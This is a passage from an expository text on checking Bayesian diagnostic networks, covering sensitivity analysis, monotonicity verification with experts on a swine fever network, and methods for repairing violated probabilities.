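Lowering the symptom rate in ill patients from 0.9 to 0.5 moves the answer by 14 percentage points, while lowering the rate in healthy patients from 0.05 to 0.01 moves it by 24. The answer depends on the ratio of the two rates, which changes less than twofold in the first case and fivefold in the second. The rate in healthy patients therefore deserves more of the expert's time. Coupé and colleagues note that medical publications often report how common a symptom is among people with a disease, but not always how common it is among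 people without it.

The plausible intervals can change the order of priorities. Coupé and colleagues show this with an invented network in which cancer that has spread can cause a brain tumour and raised blood calcium, either of which can lead to a coma. The last two columns give the change in the probability of a coma:

| Input | Estimate | Plausible interval | Change if the input goes from 0 to 1 | Change within the interval |
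|---|---|---|---|---|
| brain tumour if the cancer has spread | 0.20 | 0.05–0.50 | 3 points | 1.4 points |
| raised calcium if the cancer has spread | 0.80 | 0.75–0.85 | 12 points | 1.2 points |
| raised calcium if it hasn't | 0.20 | 0.15–0.30 | 57 points | 8.6 points |

The rate of raised calcium in patients whose cancer hasn't spread deserves the most attention, by a clear margin. The tumour rate has a quarter of the influence of the calcium rate in patients whose cancer has spread, but it deserves slightly more attention because it is so uncertain.

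### The shape of the curve

A program doesn't have to try every value of an input, because the answer always follows a simple curve. The probability of any full combination of values is a product of one entry from each table, so a single input x appears in each product at most once. Adding up such products gives a linear function of x. A probability such as Pr(a | b) divides one of these sums by another, so

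answer = (kx + l) / (mx + n),

where k, l, m and n depend on the other inputs. In the example, if x is the symptom rate in healthy patients, the answer is 0.09 / (0.9x + 0.09). Without any observations the curve is a straight line.

Three calculations are enough to determine the curve, or two if it is a line. Trying 11 values for each of the 571 inputs of ALARM, the patient-monitoring network, would take 6,281 calculations. Coupé and colleagues needed 162 with a typical patient's findings entered.

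When a variable has more than two values, changing one probability in a row means changing the others so that the row still adds up to 1. The usual rule keeps the others in the same proportion to each other. If a row is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the 0.5 rises to 0.6, the others become 0.24 and 0.16.

### Small slopes and small margins

The usual measure of an input's influence is the slope of its curve at the expert's estimate, ignoring the sign. In the example, the slope is 4.4 for the symptom rate in healthy patients and 0.25 for the rate in ill ones. But a slope describes only small changes. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* gives a case from the oesophagus network, where the input is the chance that an ultrasound of the neck wrongly shows that the cancer has spread there. For one patient, the slope is 0.53 at the experts' estimate of 0.07, but 4.74 at 0.02. The curve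 bends sharply near 0.05, so a fairly small error in the estimate could have a large effect. The paper therefore recommends reviewing inputs with a slope above 1 and also those close to such a bend. *The YODO algorithm* (2023), which presents an efficient method for these analyses, includes the distance from the bend as a separate measure.

Doctors often want to know the most likely stage of the cancer and care less about its exact probability. The relevant question is then how far an input can move before the most likely stage changes. Three inputs, each for a different patient, show that the slope is a poor guide to this:

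| Input | Estimate | Slope | Change needed to alter the most likely stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan wrongly shows cancer in nearby lymph nodes | 0.02 | 2.07 | up by 0.15 |
| polyp-shaped tumour of 5 to 10 cm has reached the muscle layer | 0.20 | 0.35 | down by 0.10 |
| CT scan wrongly shows that the tumour has invaded the central chest | 0.05 | 1.34 | down by 0.002 |

For the patient in the last row, two stages are practically tied, and more careful elicitation wouldn't separate them because no expert can tell 5% from 4.8%. The useful response is to tell the doctor that the result is too close to call, or to do another test.

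### How many inputs matter

The number of inputs that can affect the answer differs widely between networks:

| Network | Inputs | Can affect the answer with no findings | Can affect it with a patient's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM | 571 | 3 | 54 |
| Wilson's disease | 162 | 6 | 32 |
| Heart defect | 807 | 151 | 491 |
| Oesophagus | 932 | 206 | up to 826 |

Before findings are entered, only the tables for the variable of interest and the variables that lead to it matter. Once a doctor enters a symptom, the program works back from it, so the symptom's own table matters too. An analysis without findings would therefore miss most of the inputs that matter in use. With findings, the share of inputs that matter ranges from 9% in ALARM to as much as 89% in the oesophagus network.

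Researchers in the 1990s suggested that Bayesian networks are highly insensitive to inaccurate probabilities. The oesophagus results contradict this as a general rule, and the paper concludes that sensitivity may vary between applications. But an input that can affect the answer may have a negligible effect.

### Testing refinement on a heart-defect network

Coupé (2000), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks*, reports a test of the procedure on a network for children with a hole between the two lower chambers of the heart. Rules such as "severe leakage of this valve always causes a murmur" settled 560 of its 1,298 probabilities, which left 738 to estimate. The researchers prepared three versions:

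- one with equal probabilities in every row that the rules didn't settle
- one by a researcher without medical training, who spent seven hours turning descriptions such as "rare" into numbers
- one by a senior children's heart specialist, who spent about 25 hours

The cardiologist gave about 30 probabilities an hour, compared with the oncologists' 150 or more, partly because he also gave two intervals for each. He had been reluctant to give precise numbers and felt more comfortable once he could express his uncertainty.

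The researchers ran sensitivity analyses for five typical patients. For any one patient, between 70% and 88% of the 738 inputs had no effect on the answer. The most influential variables were much the same in all three versions, so rough numbers seem good enough for finding them. But the version with equal probabilities missed influential variables further away in the graph, because equal rows block influences along longer paths.

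The researchers then replaced the tables of the most influential variables in the two weaker versions with the cardiologist's, one variable at a time. For the five typical patients, the predictions quickly moved towards his. The results for 36 real patients were more mixed. The table shows the average gap between each version's predictions and those of the cardiologist's version:

| Starting version | Prediction | Gap at the start | Gap after replacing six tables |
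|---|---|---|---|
| equal probabilities | large blood flow through the hole | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| equal probabilities | normal resistance in the lung vessels | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| non-expert | large blood flow through the hole | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| non-expert | normal resistance in the lung vessels | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Starting from the non-expert's seven hours of work gave a worse final result than starting with no information, and Coupé leaves the cause to later research. Some of the non-expert's errors may have cancelled each other out until a few of the tables were replaced. Coupé recommends choosing the inputs from a large set of cases instead of a handful of typical ones. The test measured agreement with the cardiologist rather than accuracy, because reliable outcomes weren't available for the 36 patients.

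Refinement doesn't make an input less influential. Coupé found no relation between how sensitive a version was and how well informed its numbers were. A model builder therefore can't use sensitivity to judge whether the numbers are good.

### Varying one number at a time

*The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024) notes that most analyses still vary one table entry at a time, because varying several takes much more computing. Varying one at a time can make a model look more robust than it is. In the worked example, halving the frequency of the disease lowers the answer from 0.67 to 0.49, and doubling the symptom rate in healthy patients lowers it to 0.50. Making both changes lowers it to 0.32. Such combined errors are likely, because an expert who misjudges one rare event will probably misjudge others in the same way.

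The effect of one input can also depend on the value of another. In the coma example, moving the tumour rate from 0 to 1 adds 3 percentage points to the probability of a coma when 80% of patients whose cancer has spread have raised calcium. If none of them had raised calcium, the same change would add 15 percentage points.

Coupé and colleagues also vary inputs in pairs, which reveals such interactions. But the 54 inputs that matter in ALARM form 1,431 pairs, and the 491 in the heart-defect network form about 120,000. Results from varying three or more inputs at once are hard to interpret. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives an example in which two inputs each have very little effect on the probability of a positive test, and proposes studying the uncertain inputs together.

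### Does worse evidence lead to a worse diagnosis?

A model builder can also check whether the finished network's conclusions change in the directions that experts expect. For example, more severe symptoms should usually make a more severe disease more likely. The builder can test this from sign judgements alone, before assigning any numbers, but the numbers may later violate the expected pattern.

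Van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders (2012), in *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks*, define this property in two ways. A network is monotone in distribution if higher observations never lower the distribution of the output, in the sense of stochastic dominance. It is monotone in mode if higher observations never lower the output's most likely value. The two can disagree, as in this example of theirs, where the severity labels are added:

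| Severity of the disease | With milder findings | With worse findings |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0.25 | 0 |
| medium | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| high | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The worse findings raise the chance of at least medium severity from 0.75 to 1 and the chance of high severity from 0.40 to 0.45, so the network passes the test for distributions. But the most likely severity falls from high to medium, so it fails the test for modes. A network can also pass the test for modes and fail the test for distributions. If worse findings lower the probability of a disease from 0.4 to 0.1, "no disease" is the most likely value both times, even though worse findings should not make the disease less likely. Monotonicity in distribution matters more when the probabilities are used in further calculations, and monotonicity in mode matters more when users see only the most likely diagnosis.

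Checking either property is very hard in general. With 21 yes/no findings, there are about 2 million combinations, and 22 million pairs that differ in a single finding. One bad pair proves a violation, but finding it may mean searching through all of them. Calculating the probabilities for just one pair can also be hard in a large network. The combined problem is complete for the class coNP^PP, so it is as hard as any problem with both difficulties. In networks where no two variables are connected by more than one path, calculating the probabilities is easy but the search remains, and the problem is coNP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve either version in a reasonable time for every network.

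Van der Gaag and colleagues therefore propose an approximate check. The program reads the arrows' signs from the finished tables and propagates them from each finding to the output. If the result is a plus for every finding, the network is certain to be monotone in distribution, but a question mark leaves this undecided.

A question mark can be unnecessary when the sign depends on a variable that nobody can observe. In one example with two findings, the first raises the probability of the output for one value of a hidden variable and lowers it for the other. But whatever the second finding is, the probability of the output is 0.67 to 0.69 with the first finding and 0.47 to 0.57 without it, so the sign is positive. Calculating such ranges can replace some question marks with definite signs, but it takes more computing.

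The researchers tried the check on a version of the oesophagus network with two values per variable. Experts expected a constant direction for 21 test results, and the program confirmed 19. The other two were real violations and explained why the network, which was right for 85% of patients, repeatedly got the stage wrong for one group. The reduction to two values is a limitation, because the program works backwards from test results to the stage, and Carter's faulty temperature probe shows that a plus may not hold in that direction when variables have more than two values.

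The check also needs an order for each variable's values, even where there is no natural one. In *Local Monotonicity in Probabilistic Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and Tel (2007) prove that choosing the orders that give the most arrows a definite sign is NP-hard and hard to approximate. A variable with six values has 720 possible orders. An order chosen this way may also mean nothing to a doctor, so it can produce a definite sign that no expert could confirm or reject.

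Rietbergen, van der Gaag and Bodlaender (2014), in *Provisional propagation for verifying monotonicity of Bayesian networks*, later presented an algorithm that may make exact checks feasible for a range of real networks. They recommend checking a network before using it, because even carefully built models can violate monotonicity.

### Four pairs of pigs

When a network contradicts an expected direction, either the network or the expectation may be wrong. Van der Gaag, Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen (2008) examined this in *Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks with Domain Experts*, using a later version of the swine fever network with 42 variables and more than 2,400 probabilities from two experts. During the interviews, the experts had volunteered that, for example, skin haemorrhages "always" make swine fever more likely.

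The team chose five signs of illness: abnormal faeces, an unsteady gait, fever, general malaise and skin haemorrhages. These form 32 combinations, and 80 pairs of combinations differ by one sign. For each combination, the program calculated the probability that the virus was in the blood of a suckling piglet with no other symptoms. Adding fever to abnormal faeces and haemorrhages, for example, raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.017.

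In four of the 80 pairs, the extra sign lowered the probability. All four involved adding abnormal faeces to an unsteady gait and malaise, with or without fever and haemorrhages. The largest drop was from 0.017 to 0.014. The pattern suggests that a single fault in the network caused all four drops.

The team then asked two vets who hadn't worked on the network. Each pair became two cards, each listing only one pig's abnormal signs, and the vets said which pig was more likely to have swine fever, without seeing any probabilities. Both chose the pig with the additional sign without hesitation. They explained that an unsteady gait together with abnormal faeces points especially to swine fever, and they couldn't think of another disease in the network that would be more likely to cause both. All four violations were therefore errors in the model.

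This method took only four comparisons instead of 80, but it can only find errors where the network contradicts the expected direction. If both are wrong, the vets are never asked about that pair. Both vets could easily think of cases where the signs of infectious animal diseases don't all point the same way, so the other 76 pairs may include mistakes. The researchers also cite evidence that people tend to assume that more of one thing means more of another. A vet who reasoned this way would always pick the pig with more symptoms, although these two gave a specific medical reason. Including a few pairs where an extra symptom should make the disease less likely would show whether the vets were using this shortcut.

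### Repairing a violation

The team had no method for finding which part of the network to correct. In *Restoring monotonicity in Bayesian networks*, Rietbergen (2010) looks for a single probability that, if changed, would remove all the violations.

The method first excludes tables that can't help remove a violation. For a yes/no disease, for example, how common the disease is never affects whether a symptom makes it more or less likely. For each remaining probability, the program calculates the range of values that would remove each violation. This only requires solving a quadratic equation, because both sides of the comparison are ratios of linear functions. Changing a probability to any value that lies in all of its ranges removes every violation.

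One of Rietbergen's examples has an output with three values, which could be the severity of a disease:

| Severity | Share of patients | Have the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| mild | 50% | 40% |
| moderate | 30% | 20% |
| severe | 20% | 30% |

The symptom should point to more severe disease, but 63% of patients with it have mild disease, compared with 44% of those without it. The symptom also slightly raises the chance that the disease is mild or moderate, from 79% to 81%. Rietbergen lowers the symptom rate in mild cases from 40% to 30%, which corrects the comparison for "mild or moderate" but not for "mild".

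We can calculate the ranges to find which changes repair both comparisons. The "mild or moderate" comparison requires a rate of at most 36% in mild cases, and the "mild" comparison requires at most 24%, so any rate up to 24% repairs both. Raising the rate in severe cases from 30% to at least 70% also repairs both. No change to the rate in moderate cases works, because one comparison would need at least 47% and the other at most 13%.

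Rietbergen suggests choosing the smallest change, here from 40% to 24%. This disturbs the network least, but that isn't evidence that the 40% was wrong, and the mistake could be the 30% for severe cases. The symptom's overall frequency is a further check. It is 32% in the original network, 24% after the smaller change and 40% after the larger one. If hospital records showed 32%, neither repair would be right. Showing the expert all the possible repairs is therefore better than letting the program choose.

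Sometimes no change to a single probability works, and Rietbergen leaves changes to several probabilities or to the graph for later research. The cause may well be a missing arrow, in which case changing a number would only hide the mistake.

### Right directions, wrong probabilities

A network can pass all these checks and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the symptom in the worked example occurs in 30% of healthy patients, not 5%. A patient with the symptom then has a 25% chance of having the disease, but the network gives 67%. The network passes the monotonicity check because the symptom raises the probability above 10% in both cases. A sensitivity analysis would show that the 5% matters, but not that it is wrong. The analysis would reveal the possible size of the error only if the expert's plausible interval extended to 30%.

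The two vets also confirmed that abnormal faeces should raise the piglet's probability above 0.017, but nobody asked them whether 0.017 was right. A repaired network that gave either 0.018 or 0.6 would therefore be consistent with their judgement. Deciding which value is more accurate requires data from pigs with a known diagnosis, and the team had begun to compare the network's output with data from a field test.
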